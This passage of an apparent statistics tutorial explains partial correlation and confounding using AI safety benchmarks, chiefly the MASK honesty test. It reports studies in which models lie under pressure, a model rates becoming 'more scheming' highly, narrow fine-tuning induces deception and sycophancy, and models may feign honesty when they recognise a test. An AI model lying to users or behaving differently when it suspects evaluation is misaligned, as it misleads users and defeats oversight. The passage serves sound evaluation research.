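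Reliability also depends on the panel, because frontier models have smaller true differences but about the same random error. If the true standard deviation in honesty were half as large, a reliability of 0.5 would fall to 0.2. A frontier-only panel therefore weakens the correlation both by narrowing the range and by increasing the share of variation that is noise.

Errors that affect both scores can instead make the correlation look stronger than it is, as when a hosting company's failed requests lower a model's results on both the capability and honesty benchmarks. A shared scoring method may do the same. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks scored by a language-model judge from all others, pairs with the same type of scoring had clearly higher correlations, while pairs meant to measure the same concept did not. An analyst who uses one judge for both traits therefore can't assume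 that noise has made the correlation too low.

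## Controlling for other variables

Capable models and honest models may have something else in common, such as being recent. An analyst can hold release date fixed statistically and check how much of the correlation between capability and honesty remains. Whether the adjusted figure is better than the original depends on what causes what, which the analyst can't determine from the correlations alone.

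### Partial correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation left between two variables after the analyst removes the linear effect of the control variables from both. In the running example, the analyst fits one straight line that predicts capability from release date and another that predicts honesty from release date. Each model then has two residuals, which measure how much more capable and how much more honest it is than its release date would suggest. The partial correlation is Pearson's coefficient between the two sets of residuals. With a single control variable *z*, it follows from the three ordinary correlations:

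$$ r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} $$

Suppose capability and honesty each correlate 0.80 with release date. The correlation of 0.50 then becomes

$$ \frac{0.50 - 0.80 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.64)}} = \frac{-0.14}{0.36} = -0.39 $$

Both correlations can hold because they describe different comparisons. If someone picks any two models from the panel, the more capable one is probably also more honest (0.50), but if the two models came out at about the same time, the more capable one is probably less honest (−0.39). A developer can't directly infer from either correlation what would happen to honesty if a given model became more capable.

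The adjusted figure is very sensitive to how strongly the control relates to each trait:

| Capability and release date | Honesty and release date | Partial correlation of capability and honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

In the last row, controlling for date strengthens the correlation. Date explains 64% of the variance in capability but is unrelated to honesty, so removing that variance leaves the part of capability that is related to honesty.

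Controls also reduce precision. With *k* controls, the variance of Fisher's transformed value becomes about 1/(*n* − *k* − 3). For a partial correlation of −0.39 across 27 models, this gives an interval of −0.67 to just below 0 and a p-value of about 0.05, even before accounting for models from the same family. Random error also matters more after the adjustment. If it makes up 10% of the variance in a score and date explains 64%, it makes up 28% of the remaining variance.

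### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder affects both variables that the analyst is comparing. For example, a developer's funding may affect both the capability and the honesty of its models. If funding correlated at 0.71 with each, capability and honesty would correlate at 0.50 even if capability had no effect on honesty. Controlling for funding would correctly reduce this correlation to zero.

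A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. Suppose more training compute makes models more honest, but only by making them more capable. If compute correlates 0.90 with capability and capability correlates 0.60 with honesty, compute will correlate 0.54 with honesty. Controlling for capability removes the effect under study and reduces this correlation to zero, so an analyst may wrongly conclude that compute makes no difference.

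A collider is a variable that is affected by both of the variables being correlated, and controlling for it creates an association between them. Suppose capability and honesty are unrelated, but people prefer to download models that have either, so each trait correlates 0.60 with downloads. Controlling for downloads produces a partial correlation of −0.56 between capability and honesty. This happens because a weak model with many downloads must attract people for some other reason, often its honesty.

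Selection for release works the same way, even if the analyst controls for nothing. Suppose capability and honesty correlate 0.50 among all the versions that developers train, but developers release only the 20% with the highest sum of the two scores. The correlation among released models would be about −0.21. No control variable can correct this, because the unreleased versions are missing from the data.

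The formula gives −0.39 whether the third variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider. The analyst therefore has to decide on the variable's role from knowledge of how developers build models. If the question is whether capability affects honesty, the usual candidates look like this:

| Variable | Reason to control for it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Training practices that affect both traits have changed over time | It is only a stand-in for those practices |
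| Developer | Budgets and methods affect both traits | Only comparisons between one developer's models remain |
| Parameter count | Size may affect honesty by a route other than capability | If there is no such route, the control only costs precision |
| Training compute | As for parameter count | As for parameter count |
| Amount of safety training | A large budget may pay for both capability and safety training | Developers may add safety training because a model is more capable, which makes it a mediator |
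| Selection for release | None, since everything in the panel has passed it | Both traits may affect selection, which makes it a collider |

In the mediator example, compute affects honesty only through capability, so an analyst who wants the effect of capability doesn't need to control for compute. Controlling for it lowers the correlation between capability and honesty from 0.60 to 0.31 but leaves the slope at 0.60 standard deviations of honesty per standard deviation of capability. The correlation falls because models with equal compute differ less in capability, just as it fell when the panel contained only frontier models. An analyst who looked only at the correlation might wrongly infer that compute was responsible for half of the relationship.

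Safety training is harder to classify because it can be both a confounder and a mediator. Part of it may come from a budget that also pays for capability, and part may be a response to the model's capability. Controlling for it would remove some bias, but also some of capability's effect. Removing that part of the effect is right for estimating what capability does with safety training held fixed, but wrong for predicting what happens when developers build more capable models and respond to them as they usually do.

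### The objection to Safetywashing

A reader of *Safetywashing* pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety training and apply more of it. A correlation between capability and a safety benchmark may therefore reflect the history of AI development and reveal little about the benchmark. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their newest models, benchmarks of weapons-related risk would start to correlate positively with capability even though the questions hadn't changed. The reader added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by adding models with extra safety training to the panel.

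One of the authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal or intrinsic link and that they depend on the models and capability benchmarks used. He also said the paper doesn't claim the correlations will persist in more capable models or under new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist as models scale. He thought the method makes most sense within one class of models (those built with the same mix of training techniques), or even within one family.

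Most of the objection holds even if this reply is correct. Whether a problem will persist with scale depends on why the correlation exists. If safety training causes the correlation, a developer who scales up without that training could still have the problem.

The suggestion to compare models within a single class is more useful. Base models have had no chat training, so using only base models largely removes safety training as an explanation. The author reported that correlations differed between base and chat models, but by less, and less consistently, than he had expected. This is moderate evidence that safety training isn't the main cause of the correlations in general, though it could still be the main cause on a particular benchmark. Base models also still differ in their pretraining data.

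### Noisy controls

Suppose the analyst has correctly identified a confounder. Controlling for it still fails to remove all of the bias if the measurement is poor.

Take two traits that correlate 0.64 only because a third variable affects both, with a true correlation of 0.80 to each. Controlling for a perfect measure of that variable would leave zero. If the measure has reliability *ρ*, each observed correlation with it shrinks by a factor of √*ρ*, and the partial correlation becomes

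$$ \frac{0.64 - 0.64\rho}{1 - 0.64\rho} $$

| Reliability of the control | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |

A reliability of 0.7 would be acceptable for many tests, but it leaves a spurious correlation of 0.35. This correlation would narrowly miss statistical significance with 27 models (p ≈ 0.08) but reach it with 40 (p ≈ 0.03), so a larger panel makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

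Few of the controls available for language models precisely measure what matters. Release dates are exact, but they are a crude measure of safety training, since two models from the same month may have had very different amounts. Parameter counts are exact for open models but only loosely related to capability across generations, so a correlation that holds after controlling for size might not hold after controlling for capability. In the evaluation-awareness study, for example, the correlation of −0.79 barely changed when the researchers controlled for size, but a better measure of capability might have changed it more.

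An analyst who knows the control's reliability can divide the control's observed correlations by the square root of that reliability before using the formula. In the example, where the reliability is 0.7, this gives the correct answer of zero. Assuming a reliability of 0.8 instead gives 0.18, and assuming 0.6 gives −0.42. The result is therefore worth reporting for a range of plausible reliabilities.

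### Size and capability in a panel of 18 models

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell when an action is warranted. They gave models a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked whether using the tool would be wise. A model's sensitivity is how well its answers separate warranted actions from unwarranted ones. They computed it for 44 open models and, in a panel of 18, compared it with sensitivity on four existing benchmarks about when to act.

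Sensitivity on the new test correlated about 0.7 with sensitivity on three of the four. Since larger and more knowledgeable models might do better on everything, Dong and colleagues controlled separately for the logarithm of parameter count and for the score on 570 questions from MMLU. They had MMLU scores for only 15 of the 18 models, so they also gave the uncorrected correlations for those 15:

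| | BFCL | QuestBench | When2Call | When2Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models, no control | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 18 models, controlling for size | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| 15 models, no control | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.27 |
| 15 models, controlling for MMLU | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | −0.67 |

For QuestBench, the right comparison is 0.75 with 0.55, because the smaller panel had a higher correlation before controlling for MMLU. Without the third row, a reader might compare 0.69 with 0.55 and attribute the whole difference to MMLU.

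Controlling for size barely changes the three positive correlations, but controlling for MMLU lowers them considerably. This would make sense if size is a poor measure of general capability and MMLU is a better one. The correlations that remain after controlling for MMLU have p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, and the rough interval for the correlation of 0.53 is 0 to 0.83.

General capability could explain the whole correlation between the two measures of sensitivity if MMLU is too noisy to control for it fully. Assuming MMLU relates equally strongly to both measures, this would require its reliability as a measure of general capability to be below 0.6. That seems low for MMLU, but it is possible for a single benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, for example, the squared correlation between the mathematics benchmark MATH and the capability score was only 0.38. The evidence therefore slightly favours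 a skill at judging when to act that goes beyond general capability.

In contrast, the fourth benchmark's correlation fell from −0.27 to −0.67 after controlling for MMLU, which would be significant if it were the only test (p ≈ 0.01). But it is one of eight adjusted correlations on a very small panel, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test on new models than as a finding.

### Controls that contain the outcome

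A control variable can also overlap too much with the variable being studied. Dong and colleagues computed sensitivity a second way from the same answers to the same questions, and the two measures correlated at 0.96. Controlling for the second measure reduced the three positive correlations to 0.19, −0.11 and 0.08. They point out that this control removes part of the sensitivity measure itself, so the drop is not evidence that the original relationship was spurious.

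In the running example, suppose the analyst controls for a second honesty score that comes from the same answers and has a correlation of 0.96 with the first score and 0.50 with capability. The correlation between capability and honesty drops from 0.50 to 0.08, because the control leaves only the small difference between two ways of scoring the same answers, which is mostly noise.

Partial overlap is harder to notice. An analyst might control for a "general safety" index and forget that it includes the honesty benchmark. If the index averages that benchmark with one other test, unrelated to either capability or honesty, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.38. This fall is entirely an artefact, because nothing in the index explains the link between capability and honesty. The same thing can happen when a capability index shares questions with a control such as MMLU. Analysts can avoid the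 problem by listing a composite's component benchmarks before controlling for it and removing any that also appear in either of the two scores.

### Preparation for the test

Some confounders aren't in any table of model characteristics. One is how much a model has been trained on the kind of task that a benchmark uses, which *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied. This training can happen without test questions leaking into the data. For example, a developer may include worked question-and-answer data in pretraining, or choose the pretraining mixture that does best on benchmarks.

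They evaluated 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They then compared models trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices, by fitting the equation

$$ A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon $$

*A* is accuracy and *C* is pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Models below the compute threshold *c*ₑ perform at the guessing rate *r*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and *ε* is noise. The coefficient *θ* is therefore how much more accurate newer models are at equal compute.

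Most developers don't publish their training data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't control for preparation statistically. Instead, they made preparation equal by fine-tuning every model on the same task data, and then tested all the models again. The data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

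| Comparison | Difference on MMLU | Difference on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same after identical fine-tuning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with fine-tuning against the same models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same after both groups received further fine-tuning | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The last two rows come from an experiment with the older models alone. The researchers gave only some of them practice, which created a gap much like the one between old and new models, and then closed it by giving all of them more practice. The format of the questions also affected the gap. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, newer models had almost no lead when the software picked the answer with the highest likelihood as a continuation of the question. The lead grew to 12 points when the researchers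 listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the difference, because both formats used the same questions.

Two benchmarks that share a format can correlate because models trained on that format do better on both. Controlling for release date would remove only part of this correlation, since newer models differ in how much they were trained on the format.

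Preparing models equally has the opposite effect when their developers had prepared them for different things. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models with at most 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning on each benchmark's training data. It measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

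| | As released | After identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean *τ* between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Share of variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |
| The same among Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Assuming no models tie, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Uneven preparation had acted much like noise, because it raised some models' scores on some benchmarks and hid how much the benchmarks had in common. Removing the effect of a hidden variable therefore doesn't always weaken a correlation.

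Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning itself made the models more alike. Before fine-tuning the models, they ranked them by how well they predicted new text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (mean *τ* of 0.78), so the later rankings seem to reflect differences that were already there. For instruction-tuned models the agreement was only 0.51, which they attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

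Both studies measure what models can do after equal preparation, which is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model. The original scores are more relevant to someone who uses a model as released, because that user also benefits from the developer's preparation. The method requires benchmarks with training data. It also requires models that allow fine-tuning, which excludes many commercial models.

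It also works poorly for safety traits. Fine-tuning every model on honesty data would train the trait the analyst wants to compare, and could remove real differences along with those in preparation. A safer design would equalise preparation only for the capability benchmarks and measure honesty on the original models.

### Controlling for how pleasant a word sounds

Partial correlations raise the same problems when the data points aren't models. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models from five developers how much they would want to change in various ways, such as becoming more honest or less deceptive, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 173 traits, each in two directions, produced 346 average ratings per model. The author scored every trait for alignment and correlated those scores with each model's ratings. Each correlation is calculated across traits within one model, so its sample size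 of 346 is the number of average ratings, not the number of models.

Aligned traits also tend to sound nicer, so a model that simply prefers pleasant words would appear to prefer alignment. The study therefore controlled for valence, a published measure of how positive people find each word:

| Model | Correlation with alignment | After controlling for valence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.77 | 0.52 |
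| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.04 | −0.29 |

For the 16 models from developers other than xAI, the correlation fell by 31% to 77% but stayed positive. For all six versions of xAI's Grok, it became negative, and in four of them it was significantly negative. The author concludes that Grok 4.1 actively prefers misaligned traits once its liking for positive words is controlled for.

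Valence may not be only a confounder here. People may find "honest" a pleasant word because honesty is good. In that case, controlling for valence removes some of the preference for alignment the study set out to measure. The published figures imply that alignment and valence correlate at about 0.7 across traits, so the adjusted result depends on the traits where the two differ.

Many of those words are about control. The author scored "obedient", "docile" and "submissive" as aligned and "independent" and "autonomous" as misaligned, and acknowledges that this definition is controversial. A model that rates independence above docility will tend to have a negative partial correlation even if it gives deception low ratings. Grok 4.1 also gave becoming "more scheming" an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, so its ratings of independence probably don't fully explain its result. Separate correlations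 for honesty-related and control-related traits would make the finding much easier to interpret.

### Comparing a model with itself

Every control so far is meant to make different models comparable. Another approach is to change one model and measure it before and after the change. Its developer, size, release date and pretraining data stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the two measurements, even if they are unknown.

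Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used this design to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, such as insecure code or incorrect financial advice, and measured eight behaviours, including deception and sycophancy, before and after. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training data, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

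$$ \Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\text{after}) - r_b(\text{before})}{1 - r_b(\text{before})} $$

Here *r*_b is the rate of misaligned responses for behaviour *b*. A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.50.

Any fine-tuning might change a model, so a before-and-after comparison still needs a comparison group. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. They could then attribute a difference between the copies to the content of the answers.

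The researchers also checked whether the models had just become less capable, since a model that forgets facts may look dishonest. On the four behaviours scored against a reference answer, the copies trained on bad answers shifted by 0.261 on average and the matched copies by −0.023. The first group lost 1.36 percentage points on capability tests and the second gained 0.14. Across the fine-tuned models, the change in capability correlated only weakly with the shift in each behaviour (−0.04 to −0.27), so loss of capability could explain only a small part of the average shift. Capability is a mediator here, because fine-tuning can lower it and so cause wrong answers. Separating out its effect is still appropriate, because the researchers wanted to know about changes in behaviour that don't come from lost ability.

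The design also has weaknesses. The researchers ran training only once for each combination of model and dataset, so the published intervals don't include variation between runs. They also scored only coherent responses, and fine-tuning reduced coherence, by 23 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B. The scored responses may therefore be unrepresentative, a selection problem like the one with released models. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of capability, which may partly explain its shift of 0.565, the largest in the study.

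A before-and-after comparison is also narrower in scope than a correlation across models. The study shows how certain training data affects eight particular models, not whether more capable models are more honest. An analyst could adapt the design by training one copy of a model further on mathematics and code and another on an equal amount of ordinary text, then comparing their honesty. This would still test only one way of increasing capability, and the mathematics data might affect honesty other than by making the model more capable.

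The two approaches can also give different answers about the same trait. Besides sensitivity, Dong and colleagues measured each model's criterion, which is how much evidence it takes for the model to answer that acting is warranted. Across the 18 models, the criterion on their test barely correlated with the criterion on When2Call (−0.01) or QuestBench (−0.02). They then trained four models to act on less evidence in their own test and measured them on six other benchmarks. The criterion shifted towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score, in every training run, and by more than in control models.

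Part of the change on yes-or-no questions was a stronger preference for the word "yes", but the criterion also moved on When2Call, which offers four replies. With 18 models, the interval for the correlation of −0.01 runs from about −0.47 to 0.46, so there could still be a moderate link. Models may also differ on each benchmark for many reasons unrelated to a general readiness to act, and those differences can hide a shared influence that becomes visible when a researcher changes it directly.

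## A worked case: are more capable models more honest?

Two analyses from 2025 used the same honesty benchmark, MASK, and got opposite answers. The first found that models trained with more compute lie more, and the second found that models with higher capability scores lie less. The analyses differ at several of the steps described so far, and the published data are enough to test some of the possible explanations for the disagreement.

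### How MASK detects a lie

MASK compares a model's answer under pressure with the same model's answer to a neutral question. Each test item concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. Scale AI's *MASK*, the page of the benchmark's public leaderboard, describes three steps:

1. The software asks the model the question three times in neutral terms. If the answers agree, it asks two related questions and checks that those answers fit too. A model that passes has a belief, *B*.
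2. In a separate conversation, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. It might, for example, cast the model as the publicist for an exhibition of living mammoths.
3. A second language model reads the response and extracts the claim, *S*. The response is a lie if *S* contradicts *B* and honest if the two match.

A response falls into neither group if it makes no definite claim or if the model had no consistent belief. For about a quarter of the items, the prompt supplies the fact, so the software skips the first step.

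Accuracy is a separate score that compares *B* with the truth. A model with a false belief about the mammoths is inaccurate, but it is honest if it repeats that belief under pressure.

MASK's final automated verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels only 86.4% of the time in a sample of 150 examples. Some prompts also ask directly for false text, including about half of those that request disinformation. A model that complies counts as lying, so following instructions better could lower a model's honesty score.

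### Two results with opposite signs

The MASK paper studied 27 models and used training compute as its measure of capability. It scored honesty as 1 − P(Lie), the share of responses that are not lies. Compute had a Spearman correlation of −0.599 with honesty and +0.873 with accuracy (reported as −59.9% and 87.3%).

*Smarter Models Lie Less*, a later forum post, took honesty scores from the public leaderboard and compared them with scores on three capability benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions, ARC-AGI-1 has visual puzzles, and LiveBench has varied tasks that its maintainers update regularly.

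| | Correlation with honesty, all models | Models | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) | 28 | 0.32 (−0.05 to 0.65) | 25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 (0.23 to 0.70) | 26 | 0.58 (0.29 to 0.75) | 23 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 (0.15 to 0.71) | 24 | 0.59 (0.26 to 0.78) | 22 |

The brackets show 95% intervals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied unusually often for its capability, so removing it strengthens all three correlations. Removing it also shrinks the panels by two or three rows, which suggests the post counted several versions or settings of this model separately, giving it two or three times the weight of a single model.

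The post doesn't specify whether its correlation coefficients are Pearson's or Spearman's, and the intervals don't show which. For ARC-AGI-1, the reported interval is 0.23 to 0.70, but Fisher's method would give 0.17 to 0.76. The author therefore probably used another method, such as a bootstrap, which works with both coefficients.

The post cites Claude Sonnet 4's 95% on MASK as a sign that the benchmark is nearly saturated, so it must date from after 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released that model. It is probably from before 19 September, when the leaderboard already had a higher score.

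The two analyses therefore differ in most respects:

| | MASK paper | Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | Between late May and, probably, September 2025 |
| Panel | 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families | 24 to 28 models from the leaderboard |
| Capability variable | Training compute | Three benchmarks, one at a time |
| Scoring rule | 1 − P(Lie) | 1 − P(Lie) |
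| Coefficient | Spearman | Not stated |

Chance is an unlikely explanation if the models are independent. Fisher's method gives the paper's correlation a rough interval of −0.80 to −0.28, which doesn't overlap with any of the post's intervals. But the 27 models come from five families. If they provided only as much information as 10 independent models, as in the earlier example, the interval would run from −0.89 to 0.05.

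### What the scoring rule rewards

Both analyses use 1 − P(Lie), so the rule alone can't explain the reversal. It could still produce different results in different panels, because it treats every response that isn't a lie as equally good. Two invented models show how much this can matter:

| | Honest | Neither | Lie | 1 − P(Lie) | Honest / (honest + lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
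| Strong model | 55% | 5% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The weak model looks much more honest under the first rule and slightly less honest under the second. Its advantage under the first rule comes entirely from the 60% of responses in which it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

The MASK paper's results contain similar cases. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, gave 13.9% honest and 13.0% lying responses, so 73% were neither. Its score of 87% under 1 − P(Lie) is the best of the 32 models in the results table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than three times as many honest responses (46.9%) but scored 73%. On the leaderboard, Scale AI reports that only about 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or belief-free, and warns that the honesty score increases for models whose beliefs are unclear.

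A commenter on the benchmark's announcement raised this problem and proposed scoring honesty as honest/(honest + lie) instead. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and honesty was −0.72 under the original rule and −0.57 under the proposed one. The commenter attributed the difference to small models that lack beliefs.

One of the MASK researchers replied that both rules are valid. The team had avoided dropping responses in the main analysis because doing so would remove different questions for each model. The researcher also defended keeping evasive responses in the denominator, arguing that a model that always evades should count as lying 0% of the time. But MASK also classifies lies of omission as evasion, and those can mislead a user as much as a false statement.

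The paper's appendix reports three variants of the correlation with compute:

- Each model faces every pressure prompt ten times, and a single lie counts as lying. The correlation is weaker but still negative.
- The analysis leaves out questions on which the model has no consistent belief. The correlation is again weaker but negative.
- With both changes at once, there is no correlation.

*A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, the announcement, concludes from these variants that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but the researchers are not confident that it declines. This conclusion is easier to defend than a claim of decline based on the −0.599 alone, although a caption in the paper's appendix still states that models become more dishonest as they scale up.

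### Recalculating the correlation from the published scores

The MASK paper publishes the honest, lying and accuracy percentages for 32 models, so anyone can repeat the commenter's calculation. Both of the commenter's figures are correct. The table below adds three smaller panels and a third rule, which counts only explicitly honest responses. Every entry is a Pearson correlation with accuracy.

| Panel | 1 − P(Lie) | Honest / (honest + lie) | Honest responses only |
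|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 models | −0.72 | −0.57 | 0.17 |
| Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.78 | −0.75 | 0.03 |
| The 21 models with accuracy above 60% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The same without Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

The second row weakens the commenter's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is among the most accurate models and by far the most honest under the proposed rule. Without it, the two rules give nearly the same correlation. The gap between −0.72 and −0.57 therefore comes mostly from one model and provides little evidence about small models without beliefs.

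The third rule removes the negative correlation altogether, but it has the opposite bias to 1 − P(Lie). A model without a belief can't count as honest under this rule, so ignorance lowers weak models' scores instead of raising them.

Accuracy is also an awkward measure of capability here. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about a later replication, points out that MASK counts a response without a consistent belief as not a lie for honesty and as incorrect for accuracy. A missing belief therefore raises the honesty score and lowers the accuracy score, which builds a negative correlation into the data. The paper's main result avoids this overlap because it measures capability by compute, which doesn't depend on the model's answers.

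Averages show where the negative correlation comes from:

| | Honest | Neither | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 models with accuracy below 60% | 23.9% | 49.7% | 26.4% |
| The 21 models with accuracy above 60% | 23.5% | 32.5% | 44.0% |

The stronger and weaker models are equally likely to give an honest response, but the stronger ones lie more, and the weaker ones more often give a response that is neither honest nor a lie. The published table doesn't separate evasion from missing beliefs, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. The correlation with compute weakens in the appendix variants that leave out missing beliefs, which suggests that missing beliefs account for part of it.

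Results from one model family also suggest that missing beliefs don't fully explain the correlation. The table includes seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from the same generation. From the smallest to the largest, the share of lies rises from 15.1% to 49.7%, and honest/(honest + lie) falls from 0.51 to 0.31. The Spearman correlation between size and honesty is −0.96 under both rules. Larger models in this family were therefore more likely to lie when they committed to a claim. The questions could still explain some of this, because the smallest models have beliefs only about the easier facts, and pressure to deny an easy fact may work less well.

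### Leaving out weak models

In the recalculation, the correlation under 1 − P(Lie) goes from −0.72 to 0.03 when the panel includes only models with accuracy above 60%. The cut-off is arbitrary, but no model's accuracy falls between 53.2% and 61.8%, so any cut-off in that gap selects the same models.

The data are consistent with lying increasing with capability among weak models and then leveling off, but they don't establish it. The 21 stronger models span a much narrower range of accuracy, and by the earlier formula for a restricted range, that alone would shrink the correlation from −0.72 to about −0.36. The interval around their observed correlation of 0.03 runs from −0.41 to 0.45, which includes −0.36.

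Either way, the panel of models could plausibly explain why the forum post didn't find a strong negative correlation. The leaderboard includes few models as small as those at the bottom of the paper's table, and the three capability benchmarks mostly list strong models. But a restricted range can't turn a negative straight-line relationship positive, so leaving out weak models can't account for the correlations of 0.52 and 0.47.

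The choice of questions could also have affected the panels differently. According to Scale AI, contributors wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against seven models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. If the prompts work best on models like these, both much weaker and much newer models will look more honest than they are. That would tend to produce a negative correlation in a panel that ends soon after 2024 and a positive one in a panel that begins then. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since Llama 3.1 8B lied in only 23.7% of its responses in the paper, but it would be easy to test with prompts that contributors wrote without trying them on any model.

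### Capability variable, coefficient and developer

The choice of correlation coefficient probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. In the published data, accuracy and 1 − P(Lie) have a Spearman correlation of −0.63 and a Pearson correlation of −0.72 across the 32 models, so switching from one to the other wouldn't bring the paper's result anywhere near +0.5.

The choice of capability variable is harder to rule out. Replacing compute with accuracy leaves the correlation negative in the paper's data, but this is a weak test because of the overlap through missing beliefs. Compute and benchmark scores can diverge a lot in newer models, because extra training on reasoning raises scores for relatively little extra compute. Analysts also have to estimate compute for most closed models. The forum post's three benchmarks give quite different results, but each has a different panel, so it is unclear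 how much of the gap between 0.15 and 0.52 comes from the benchmarks themselves.

The most plausible explanation for the positive correlation is that some developers trained for honesty and also made very capable models. The MASK researchers thought the differences in their data came more from design decisions and fine-tuning than from pretraining. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) later reported that training the model to be honest reduces deception, which xAI measured with MASK.

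Scores on the leaderboard as of September 2025 support this explanation. These five models all came out between March and May 2025:

| Model | Developer | 1 − P(Lie) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | Anthropic | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Google | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 53.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 49.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral | 42.6% |

Scores differ by more than 50 points among models released within three months of each other, so release date alone explains little of the variation. Capability is also an unlikely cause of such a large gap, because these models differ only modestly in capability.

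Honesty doesn't rise steadily with capability within a single developer's range either. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scored 79.0%, while the newer and more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3%. Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) scored 87.9%, below the smaller Sonnet 4. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 49.7% at its low reasoning setting to 48.9% at medium and 46.8% at high. Pooling models from all developers could therefore produce a clear positive correlation that comes mostly from differences between developers.

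Settings complicate the comparison as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points higher on honesty with its thinking mode on, so an analyst who lists both modes has two very different data points for one model. Some scores also changed between the paper and the leaderboard. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 71.7% in the paper to 61.4% on the leaderboard, while DeepSeek R1 rose from 45.6% to 57.3%. The leaderboard uses 500 private questions, for which the random error is about 2 points, so the new questions alone probably don't explain changes this large. A different hosting company or different settings might explain them.

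The forum post also considers less welcome explanations, such as models recognising that the scenarios are fictional and pretending to be honest. MASK scores can't rule this out. Developers could also have trained their models on prompts that resemble MASK's, and the private questions only protect against memorised answers.

### Results for newer models

The replication project ran MASK on seven newer frontier models and found that most continued the paper's trend of lower honesty with more compute. Two were much more honest than the trend predicts, and both were at or near the top on accuracy. The project describes the frontier as split into two groups. The evidence for a split is suggestive at most, because the preview gives no figures and the project had to estimate compute for closed models. If the split is real, a single correlation would describe these models poorly, and its sign would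 depend on how many models from each group the analyst includes.

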